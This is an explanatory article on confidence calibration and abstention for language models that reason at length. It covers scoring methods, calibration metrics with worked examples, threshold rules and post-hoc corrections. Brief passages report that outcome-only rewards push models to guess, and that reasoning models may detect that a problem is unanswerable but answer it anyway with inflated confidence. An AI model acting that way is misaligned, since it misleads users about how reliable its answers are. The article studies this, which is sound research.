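# Calibration of confidence in long reasoning chains and training models to abstain

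## Confidence, calibration and abstention

A large language model can give a confidence with its answer, which is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. The model is calibrated if these estimates match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Abstention means declining to answer, either because the answer would probably be wrong or because the question has none. A system that withholds doubtful answers needs a way to identify them, such as a confidence estimate. This is harder when a model reasons at length before answering, because an early mistake can invalidate every later step without leaving any sign in the final answer.

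Suppose someone asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by none of 3, 5 and 7. The usual method is to count the multiples of each, subtract the overlaps, add back the numbers divisible by all three, and subtract the total from 1,000. On its first line, the model writes that there are 334 multiples of 3, when there are 333. Every later line is correct given that number: 200 multiples of 5, 142 of 7, 141 to subtract for the pairs, 9 to add back, 544 in total, and 1,000 − 544 = 456. The model checks the subtraction, finds no mistake, and reports 456 with 95% confidence, but the right answer is 457. That confidence is justified for almost every line of the working but not for the answer, which carries the error from the first line. More reasoning does not always help. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on one set of questions that models got wrong at every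 depth of reasoning, deeper reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers.

Researchers call the working a reasoning chain, the sequence of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Models learn to write long chains largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the set-up that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model puts its reasoning between two markers and its final answer in a box. A program compares the boxed answer with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and training shifts the model towards outputs that get higher rewards on average. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that only the final answer determines the reward. So the chain with one slip on its first line gets the same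 0 as gibberish, and 456 gets 0 whether the model reports 95% confidence or 20%. "I don't know" also gets 0, so the model has an incentive to guess. According to *JudgeRLVR* (2026), this kind of training also pushes many models towards a searching style, with tentative branches, revised steps and explicit self-correction, and the longer chains that result have more places where a mistake can occur.

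### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers can't measure a model's confidence directly, so they construct a score, usually from token probabilities, a number the model writes down, a true-or-false question about the answer, or agreement among repeated samples. These methods can give different scores for the same answer.

Token probabilities require little extra computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token it writes. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) scores an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is the m-th root of the product of the m probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684 and the score is 0.88. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*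 (2025) notes that raw token probabilities do not always track whether the meaning is reliable, and that companies that sell access to a model may not reveal them. In long reasoning, token probabilities can also be high when an earlier step is wrong. Once the chain contains "1,000 − 544 =", the model is almost certain to continue with 456, even if 544 is incorrect.

Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes as part of its reply. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question again with its own full response and gives a score from 0 to 100. This works with any model that can follow an instruction, but the score depends on how the prompt is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) held the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. The scores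 moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to change between 4% and 9% of decisions in a system that releases answers scoring above 0.8.

P(True) sits between these two. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability that the model gives to the token for "true". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. With no worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities bunched near 50% and were poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonable, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the rest. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, clearly on short answers but less on programming tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school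 mathematics problems that the model solved in written steps. The method therefore gave less help on longer answers, even though these were only a few lines long.

Agreement among repeated samples, often called self-consistency, measures a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. One runs the question n times and takes the share of runs that reach the most common answer. If six of eight runs end in 457, the confidence is 0.75. Some papers use the name for a different quantity. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also selects the most common answer, from four runs (32 for AIME, a mathematics competition), but averages the confidence the model stated in the runs that reached that answer.

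Agreement between runs is misleading when they share a mistake. If the model habitually rounds 333.3 up, all eight runs arrive at 456 and the score is 1. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples per question and found unanimous support for four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight, though these counts are tiny. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) has more data and a cleaner comparison. Qwen3 models answered each problem eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, using the same weights. On the MATH-500 problems, the larger model's wrong answers coincided at a rate of 0.487 with reasoning and 0.297 without, so agreement was a less trustworthy sign of correctness with reasoning on.

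### Measuring a score on ten answers

The table shows ten invented answers from one model, with the counting problem as number 4. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
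| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.95 | wrong | 0.9025 |
| 5 | 0.80 | right | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.60 | wrong | 0.36 |

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. The four answers at 0.95 have an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.20. The four at 0.80 have an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.30, and the two at 0.60 have an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.60. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.32, compared with 0 for perfect calibration.

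Real models do worse than this on hard questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next stated an average confidence of 0.935 and had an ECE of 0.816. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy was about 12%.

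Grouping can change the ECE substantially. Suppose five right answers have confidence 0.40 and five wrong ones have 0.60. If the two sets are grouped separately, the gap is 0.60 in each group, and so is the ECE. If all ten are in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.50 and the ECE is 0, even though every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while others divide the confidence scale into equal widths. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, asks leaderboards to state which method they use, which seems a minimal requirement.

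The Brier score doesn't require grouping the answers. It is the mean of the last column, 2.99 / 10 = 0.299, and lower is better. Confident errors raise it sharply, and answer 4 alone contributes nearly a third of the total. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.50 would provide no information but would score 0.25, which is better than the score for the ten confidences in the table.

They do contain information, though, which shows up in discrimination, or how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It can be computed by pairing every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 pairs here. A pair scores 1 when the right answer has the higher confidence and one half for a tie. The three right answers at 0.95 contribute 13.5 points and the two at 0.80 contribute 6, so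 AUROC is 19.5 / 25 = 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.78, while the ECE would fall to 0.21.

A low ECE is not evidence that a score can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If all ten confidences were instead 0.50, the score would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, because half of the answers are right. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair would be tied. The score would give no reason to trust answer 1 more than answer 10, so a system that used it could only release all the answers or none.

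Kadavath and colleagues also found that adding examples to the prompt improved the calibration of P(True) much more than its discrimination, as measured by AUROC. Their models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this. Comparisons between sources of confidence usually focus on discrimination. On 100 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for their two models' verbalised confidence, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. Each model made only eight or nine errors, and the questions were short and factual, so these results are weak evidence about mathematics.

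Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. In the table, releasing only answers with confidence above 0.90 gives 40% coverage and 75% accuracy on the released answers. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 gives 80% coverage and 62.5% accuracy. Accuracy can be badly misleading when reported without coverage, and so can calibration. Ravikumar observes that a model that answers only easy questions will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

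### When abstaining pays

Chow worked out the optimal rule for setting such a threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the modern version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c, and the system should reject an input whenever its most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the system should answer only when that probability is above 90%.

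For question answering it is handier to put the price on errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose λ points. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. That beats 0 when p(1 + λ) > λ, which is to say when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The break-even point is 0.5 with λ = 1 and 0.75 with λ = 3. With λ = 9 it is 0.9, because one error cancels nine correct answers. With λ = 0 it is 0, so any guess with a nonzero chance of being correct is worth making.

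An external threshold applies this rule outside the model by releasing an answer only if its confidence score exceeds the break-even point. The results below come from applying the threshold to the ten unadjusted confidences.

| λ | Break-even point | Answers released | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 8 | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −6 |

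Abstaining on every question would have scored 0 in every row, so the system never gains anything by following the optimal rule. The rule is sound, but it requires the probability that an answer is correct, and the system's confidence scores overstate that probability. In hindsight, the scores for the three groups should have been 0.75, 0.50 and 0. With those scores, the system would have released the first four answers at λ = 1, for 2 points, and nothing at λ = 3 or λ = 9.

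Wang and colleagues saw something similar with real models. For penalties of 10 or more, they replaced each model's own choice, which was nearly always to answer, with the choice the rule gave for its stated confidence. All ten models scored better. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from −0.517 to −0.169 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Stated confidence was therefore worth using even though it was inflated, but all ten models still scored below 0, the score for never answering.

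The same rule applies on other scales. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses a scale that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected score is p for answering and t for abstaining, so answering is better when p > t. Setting t = λ/(1 + λ) makes this scale equivalent to the one with penalties. If U is the score with penalties, the new score is t + (1 − t)U. At λ = 3, the scores 1, 0 and −3 become 1, 0.75 and 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −τ for a wrong answer, where τ is the threshold, so the expected score for answering is p − τ. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer gains 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

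More generally, Ravikumar shows that any three rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors reduce to a single threshold, as long as a correct answer has a higher reward than an abstention and an error has no higher reward than an abstention. The threshold is the difference between the rewards for abstaining and for an error, divided by the difference between the rewards for a correct answer and for an error. The choice of scale doesn't affect any decision, but it affects how large a result looks. The loss of 6 points on ten answers at λ = 9 is 0.6 per question with penalties and 0.06 per question when the reward for abstaining is 0.9.

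### Two reasons to abstain

So far every question has had a right answer that the model might miss, but some questions can't be answered by any model. If the counting problem ran from 1 to "the number on the board" and the model wasn't told that number, the problem would be one of these. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes whether a question is answerable, which depends only on the question, from whether a response is likely to be right, which also depends on the response and the model that produced it. The survey also covers refusals that protect human values, such as declining to help with something dangerous. These refusals follow from a policy about what a model should do, so a model may refuse a question that it could answer perfectly.

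The difference affects how abstentions are graded. On a question without an answer, abstaining is correct for every model, so the grader can decide this in advance. Ravikumar's example is asking a model for the current time in a named village when it has no tool for looking it up. On the original counting problem, abstaining is right for a model that usually makes a mistake and wrong for one that usually gets 457, so the correct grade can change after another month of training. Whether a model knows an answer is also a matter of degree. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target. A question with 20 correct answers out of 30 falls between known and unknown. Under Chow's rule, the model should answer it at λ = 1 and abstain at λ = 3.

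A model's ability to predict what it knows may transfer poorly to other kinds of questions. When trained only on trivia, the P(IK) predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on GSM8K, where the model had to reason its way to the answer. Answerability is a separate problem, and Wen and colleagues note that confidence scores capture it poorly. A model can be quite sure of its arithmetic on a problem that lacks a number it needs. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. If so, these models need to act on a signal they already have, whereas the model that wrote 334 had no such signal.

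Studies often don't distinguish between abstaining because a question is unanswerable and abstaining because the model can't answer it reliably. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark built around unanswerable questions, uses another language model to judge whether each reply abstains. The judge's instructions accept a reply that recognises the answer "is unknown or is out of scope of its knowledge", which covers both reasons. A model could therefore score highly by detecting missing information, even if it never abstains when its own arithmetic is unreliable.

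## How post-hoc calibration works and what it leaves unchanged

Post-hoc calibration corrects a model's confidence scores without changing the model. If answers given at 95% confidence are right only 75% of the time, it changes the 95% to 75%. It does this with a function fitted on earlier answers labelled right or wrong. The function takes the model's raw score for an answer and returns a corrected probability, which can then be compared with an external threshold. The usual methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. All three can bring confidence much closer to accuracy, but they do little or nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

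### Fitting the correction

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on log-odds. A confidence p has log-odds z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.94 for p = 0.95. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T, the temperature, before converting back:

q = σ(z / T).

With T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and with T = 0.5 it becomes 0.997. A temperature above 1 therefore softens overconfident scores, and one below 1 sharpens underconfident scores. The same arithmetic controls how random a model's text is, but here it is applied after the answer is fixed, so it changes only the score.

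Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularized temperature scaling as a correction for overconfident image and text classifiers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a statistical test for calibration that Cox published in 1958.

To choose T, one minimises the average cross-entropy over the labelled examples. A right answer given with confidence q adds −ln q to the total loss, and a wrong one adds −ln(1 − q). At a confidence of 0.95, these are 0.05 and 3.00, so a few confident errors are enough to raise T. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in 1/T and that a single value of T minimises it as long as the examples include at least one error. If there are no errors, the best temperature is 0, which makes the model completely certain of everything. A small set of examples can easily contain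 no errors, and one safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

Platt scaling has two parameters, a slope and an intercept:

q = σ(az + b).

One fits a and b by minimising the same cross-entropy. The slope a corresponds to 1/T, and the intercept b shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. Without an intercept, a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature, even if most such answers are labelled wrong.

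Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong), without assuming a formula. The algorithm sorts the examples by raw score and computes the share of right answers at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share than the score below it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both the share of right answers in the combined group. It repeats this until the shares never decrease as the score rises.

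The next table applies all three to the ten invented answers from the previous section. The first row shows the share of correct answers at each raw confidence, which is what a perfect correction would return.

| | At 0.95 | At 0.80 | At 0.60 | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | | | |
| Raw scores | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.299 | 0.78 |
| Temperature (T = 4.05) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.235 | 0.78 |
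| Platt (a = 1.21, b = −2.19) | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.187 | 0.78 |
| Isotonic | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.78 |

Temperature scaling can't bring the lowest group below 0.5, so its ECE stays fairly high. Isotonic regression looks perfect only because the table measures it on the answers used to fit it. Both answers at 0.60 were wrong, so isotonic regression would give the next answer at 0.60 a confidence of 0.

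Temperature scaling, the least flexible method, often does best on real data. Guo and colleagues fitted and tested each method on separate labelled data. For a 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories, ECE was 16.5% before correction, 5.0% after isotonic regression and 1.3% after temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which replaces the single temperature with a full matrix of parameters, overfitted and raised ECE to 25.5%. Isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on two film-review tasks. Temperature scaling made ECE very slightly worse on a set of news articles where it was already 0.85%.

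### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC is 0.78 in every row of the table because it depends only on the order of the scores, and the corrections preserve that order. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both increasing functions, so if one answer has a higher raw score than another, it also has a higher corrected score.

The same argument applies to thresholds. Releasing every answer with a corrected score above t is equivalent to releasing every answer with a raw score above the number that the function maps to t. A system could therefore release the same answers without the correction by choosing a different threshold.

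The correction puts the threshold in the right place. With the Platt scores, the break-even rule earns 2, 0 and 0 points at penalties of 1, 3 and 9, compared with 0, −4 and −6 with the raw scores. But the wrong answer to the counting problem is still tied with three right ones for the highest confidence.

Perfectly calibrated confidence can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In an extreme case, a model gives ten answers, all at 0.95 confidence, and six are right. Scaling with a temperature of about 7.3 lowers every confidence to 0.60 and reduces ECE from 0.35 to 0. But AUROC stays at 0.5, and any threshold still releases either all ten answers or none. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and an abstention scores 0. Before the correction, the system answers everything and loses 6 points. Afterward, it abstains on everything and scores 0. A confidence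 score that separated the six right answers from the four wrong ones would let it earn 6 points.

The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, and this split shows how much a correction could gain. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of similar confidence, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. The equation is exact when all the scores in a group are equal. For the ten answers at 0.95, these terms give 0.1225 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.3625. The correction removes the first term and leaves a Brier score of 0.24. No increasing function can lower it further, because it would give all ten answers the same new score and resolution would stay at zero.

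Isotonic regression is a partial exception to the ranking argument because it can merge different scores into ties. Suppose that, in the labelled examples, two of the four answers scored 0.95 are right, and three of the four scored 0.80. Isotonic regression gives all eight a score of 0.625. AUROC on those eight answers rises from 0.37 to 0.5 because their original order was misleading. But if the lower-scored answers were right more often only by chance in a small sample, the merge loses useful information about future answers.

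Platt scaling can also reverse a ranking if the fitted slope is negative. This matters only for a score that is worse than chance, and one of the studies below found such a score.

For a multiple-choice question, temperature scaling divides the logit of every option (the number that the model turns into a probability) by T. Mattei and Loureiro show that this never changes the order of the options within a question, so the chosen answer stays the same. It can, however, change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has one option at 0.62 and three that share the rest equally. At T = 2 the leading probabilities become 0.55 and 0.42, so the second answer drops below the first. AUROC can therefore move a little in either direction, although T is not fitted to improve it.

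### Corrections to language models' scores

Rescaling can correct much of the error in a language model's probabilities when they already rank cases reasonably well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of related biology experiments and asked how probable a hypothesis was, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line. The label came from the result of an experiment the models didn't see. The models estimated the probability that a hypothesis was true, rather than that their own answer was correct, but the mathematics is the same.

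In each of three fields, half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, scoring 0.277 and 0.288. Both ranked the hypotheses better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their probabilities were generally too low. Platt scaling brought their calibration close to that of models trained specifically for this task but did not change how well they ranked the hypotheses.

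Splitting the Brier score into its components indicates how much of the deficit recalibration could correct. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the open model that Igoe and colleagues later trained, scored 0.297 when it reasoned before answering, and reliability accounted for 0.083 of that. Without this term the score would be about 0.21, close to the 0.207 that the model reached after training with reasoning, so most of the difference was in the scale of its confidence. This calculation assumes a perfect correction in each field, which two parameters may not achieve. Even a perfect correction would leave a gap to the best trained version, a classifier that outputs a number directly and reached a Brier score of 0.177. The classifier's AUROC was 0.820, against 0.704 for the untrained model, and a better scale can't close that gap.

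Igoe and colleagues argue that recalibration is no substitute for training because it needs labels. This is only partly convincing, since their training used 32,000 labelled hypotheses from each field, while Platt scaling fits only two parameters. The objection is stronger for a field with no labels. When they trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in reliability, but practically none of the improvement in resolution. They acknowledge that the improvement in reliability may have transferred partly because, by design, exactly half of the hypotheses in every field were true.

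Temperature scaling has also worked on probabilities produced by a long exchange. In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) describe a system of the same name that questions a user over many turns and keeps a probability for each possible answer. They tested temperature scaling on these probabilities for five models on 140 clinical cases and three models on 100 detective cases, correcting each case with a temperature fitted on all the others. ECE, cross-entropy and the Brier score improved for all eight pairs of model and task. On the clinical cases, ECE fell by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.0. The samples are small and the models shared the same cases, but an improvement on every measure for every pair is unlikely to be due to chance.

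### A correction fitted on other questions

In that study, the fitted temperatures were above 1 for every model on the clinical cases, where the probabilities were overconfident, and below 1 for every model on the detective cases, where they were underconfident. The three models tested on the detective cases were also tested on the clinical ones, so the same model needed its confidence lowered on the clinical cases and raised on the detective cases. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 lowers a probability of 0.80 to 0.67, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.94. Using the temperature fitted to the other task would therefore make the calibration worse. Echarghaoui and colleagues warn against assuming that one temperature will transfer across tasks.

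Calibration error also varied across the biology tasks. Claude Opus 5 had an error of 0.33 on the drug experiments and 0.08 on published genetic associations, by a measure similar to ECE that doesn't require grouping predictions by confidence. A correction large enough for the drug experiments would be far too large for the genetic associations.

All three methods assume, as Guo and colleagues state explicitly, that the labelled examples and the later questions come from the same distribution. If they don't, a correction can make the confidence scores less accurate. Suppose a system learns from hard questions to turn 0.95 into 0.60, then receives easier questions on which answers scored at 0.95 are right 90% of the time. The raw score would have been off by 0.05, but the corrected one is off by 0.30. The prompt is also part of the distribution, so a correction fitted under one wording can't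 account for the shifts in verbalised confidence that Meyer and colleagues found between equivalent prompts.

In BALAR, the calibrated probabilities may not describe the answer that the user receives. The system passes its conclusions and the dialogue to another model call, which writes the final answer and may pick a different option from the most probable one. With Qwen2.5-32B on the detective cases, the most probable option was right 63% of the time and the final answer 47%. Perfectly calibrated confidence in the most probable option would therefore overstate the final answer's accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. On the clinical cases, the final answer was right more often than the most probable option, at 73.6% against 62.9%. The labels used to fit the calibration need to refer to the answer that the system releases.

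### Wrong decisions and uninformative scores

Post-hoc calibration can't correct a wrong answer, even when it is fitted on the right questions. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on whether one variable directly causes another, using six published causal graphs as the reference. In a chain from viral exposure to infection to a positive test, exposure affects the test only through infection, so the correct reply for exposure and test is "no". The models answered "yes" for 40.0% of such indirect pairs and 36.0% of pairs with cause and effect reversed, compared with 28.2% of other pairs without a direct link. They stated a confidence of at least 80% in 80.8% of the indirect errors and 84.6% of the reversed ones. Some of these errors may be defensible, since a published graph reflects its makers' choices about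 detail.

For two of the larger models, Kumar and colleagues then rescaled the saved logits for "yes" and "no" at a range of temperatures. Higher temperatures lowered ECE and the Brier score for Gemma-4-31B, while both metrics changed less for Qwen2.5-72B. No reply changed, because dividing both logits by the same positive number does not change which is larger. AUROC was nearly constant. With only two labels, rescaling should preserve the ranking of the scores and leave AUROC unchanged, so the small differences are probably due to rounding among scores very close to 1.

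An intercept can do slightly more here. Platt scaling with a negative intercept b, applied to the probability of "yes", turns the weakest "yes" replies into "no", which could help models that answer "yes" too often. But it changes every "yes" below the same cut-off, including the correct ones. An open question has no second label to switch to, so lowering the confidence in an answer of 456 doesn't produce 457.

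The scores were also poor at separating right replies from wrong ones. Confidence from the logits had an AUROC of 0.582 for the larger models and was often near 1 whether the reply was right or wrong. Verbalised confidence was worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.358 for the smaller models and 0.448 for the larger ones. A negative slope would help here, since reversing the smaller models' scores would raise their AUROC from 0.358 to 0.642. Temperature scaling can't reverse the order of the scores, and isotonic regression would tend to flatten them into a constant.

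Using a different score helped more than rescaling did. When Kumar and colleagues asked each question with five kinds of prompt and used the share of matching replies as confidence, AUROC reached 0.772 for the larger models. Keeping only links with a score of at least 0.8 removed 44.7% of the links from the reconstructed graphs and raised the share that were correct from 25.0% to 33.1%. The gain was modest, and with six graphs, the advantage of this agreement score over the other scores was not statistically significant. But applying an increasing function to the old score can't produce this kind of gain. Estimators that read the whole reasoning trace are also meant to provide a better initial score.

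Post-hoc calibration therefore needs labelled examples from the distribution on which the system will run, and a raw score that already carries information about correctness. Either requirement can fail when reasoning is long. A correction fitted to a mix of short and long chains may suit neither, and a score based on the last line of reasoning may carry no information about an error in the first line.

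## How errors and confidence move through a chain of steps

A language model computes the probability of each token given all the text before it. When an answer follows a long chain of reasoning, the probability of the answer's tokens is therefore conditional on that chain, and it can be 99% even if the chain contains a mistake. The probability that the answer is right also depends on the earlier steps. It usually falls as a problem needs more steps, though it can fall more slowly, or barely at all, if the model catches its own mistakes.

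### The probability of the answer's tokens

Let x be the question, r the reasoning chain and y the answer. The probability that a model writes both the chain and the answer is a product, which *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing among several chains, uses to rank them:

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) × p(y | r, x).

The second factor is the probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose that, on the first line of the counting problem, the model gives 333 a probability of 0.8 and 334 a probability of 0.2, and that every later step is correct given that number. It then answers 457 in 80% of runs and 456 in the other 20%. In both cases the last subtraction is easy, so the answer's tokens have a probability close to 1, and the uncertainty appears only in the token probabilities on the first line.

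Multiplying by the first factor doesn't solve the problem, because p(r | x) is the probability of one exact wording. A chain of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, whether or not the reasoning is sound. To recover the doubt on the first line, one has to add up all the chains that could lead to the answer:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | r, x), summed over every possible chain r.

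This sum is 0.2 for 456. Nobody can compute it for long reasoning, because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) approximates it by keeping at most ten tokens of the reasoning and trying alternatives to one of them at a time. Agreement among repeated samples also gives an estimate. But even the exact sum would be the probability that the model gives an answer, not the probability that the answer is right.

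Reasoning can also raise the probability of an answer just by repeating it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this on 200 questions from MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images. The model reasoned and answered several times in a row, with all its earlier reasoning and answers in its context. The first answer was somewhat uncertain, but after a single round the probability of the answer's tokens rose to nearly 1. This is an extreme case, because a model that has just given an answer will tend to repeat it. The paper argues that a single chain building towards a conclusion has the same effect to a lesser degree.

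### Five steps and thirty steps

Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time when all earlier steps are right, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. The answer to an n-step problem is then right with probability 0.98ⁿ. Suppose also that half the problems have 5 steps and half have 30, and that the model assigns 99% probability to the last token in both cases.

| | 5 steps | 30 steps |
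|---|---|---|
| Probability of the last token | 99% | 99% |
| Share of answers that are right | 90.4% | 54.5% |
| Confidence after a single correction | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Error in the corrected confidence | 17.9 points too low | 17.9 points too high |

Every answer has the same raw score, so a correction gives them all the same new score. The best choice is the overall accuracy, about 72%. On new questions with the same mix of lengths, the corrected scores would have an ECE of 0. The 18-point errors appear only when one measures short and long chains separately.

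They still affect decisions. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the break-even confidence is 75%, so the system abstains on every problem and gives up an average of 0.62 points on each short one.

If all the chains in deployment are long, the errors no longer cancel. Confidence stays at 72% while accuracy is 55%, so ECE is 0.18. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point is 67%. Confidence is above that, so the system releases every answer and loses an average of 0.36 points per question, which is worse than never answering. A correction fitted only on short chains would be worse still, giving 90% confidence to answers that are right 55% of the time.

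A correction that took length into account would fix the problem in this example. One could fit a separate correction for each length, or add the number of steps to Platt scaling as a second input. Short chains would then get 90% and long ones 55%, and AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.72 because the score would rank short chains above long ones. Both options are still post-hoc calibration, so the example is an argument only against a single pooled correction. Length can't separate the right 30-step answers from the wrong ones, however, because they would all still have the same score.

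Length is harder to use with real chains, because nobody tells the system how many steps a problem needs. The number of tokens is available, though, and is informative. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards chains with low token confidence and found that, on the chains it studied, much of what the method detected was length. But two chains of the same length can differ in how likely they are to be right. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. An isolated early correction was often compatible with a right answer, whereas wrong chains more often contained serious backtracking that persisted and clustered near the end.

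### When errors are not independent

Multiplying step probabilities doesn't itself require independence. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, write the probability that every step succeeds as a product in which each factor is conditional on success so far, and this is exact. Replacing the product with 0.98ⁿ adds the assumption that the factors are all equal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumption to calculate how long a chain can be before its success rate falls to s:

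n = ln s / ln p,

where p is the accuracy of a step. For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 34 steps at 98% and 69 steps at 99%, so halving the error rate doubles the length. They present the formula as an illustration, and their own experiments contradict its assumptions.

Because problems differ in difficulty, success falls more slowly as chains get longer than it would if every step were equally likely to succeed. Suppose steps never fail on half of the problems and succeed 96% of the time on the other half. The average success rate on the first step is 98%, but 65% of 30-step chains succeed, compared with 55% if every step had a 98% chance of success. Only chains on the hard problems fail, so the chains that are still correct come increasingly from the easy ones.

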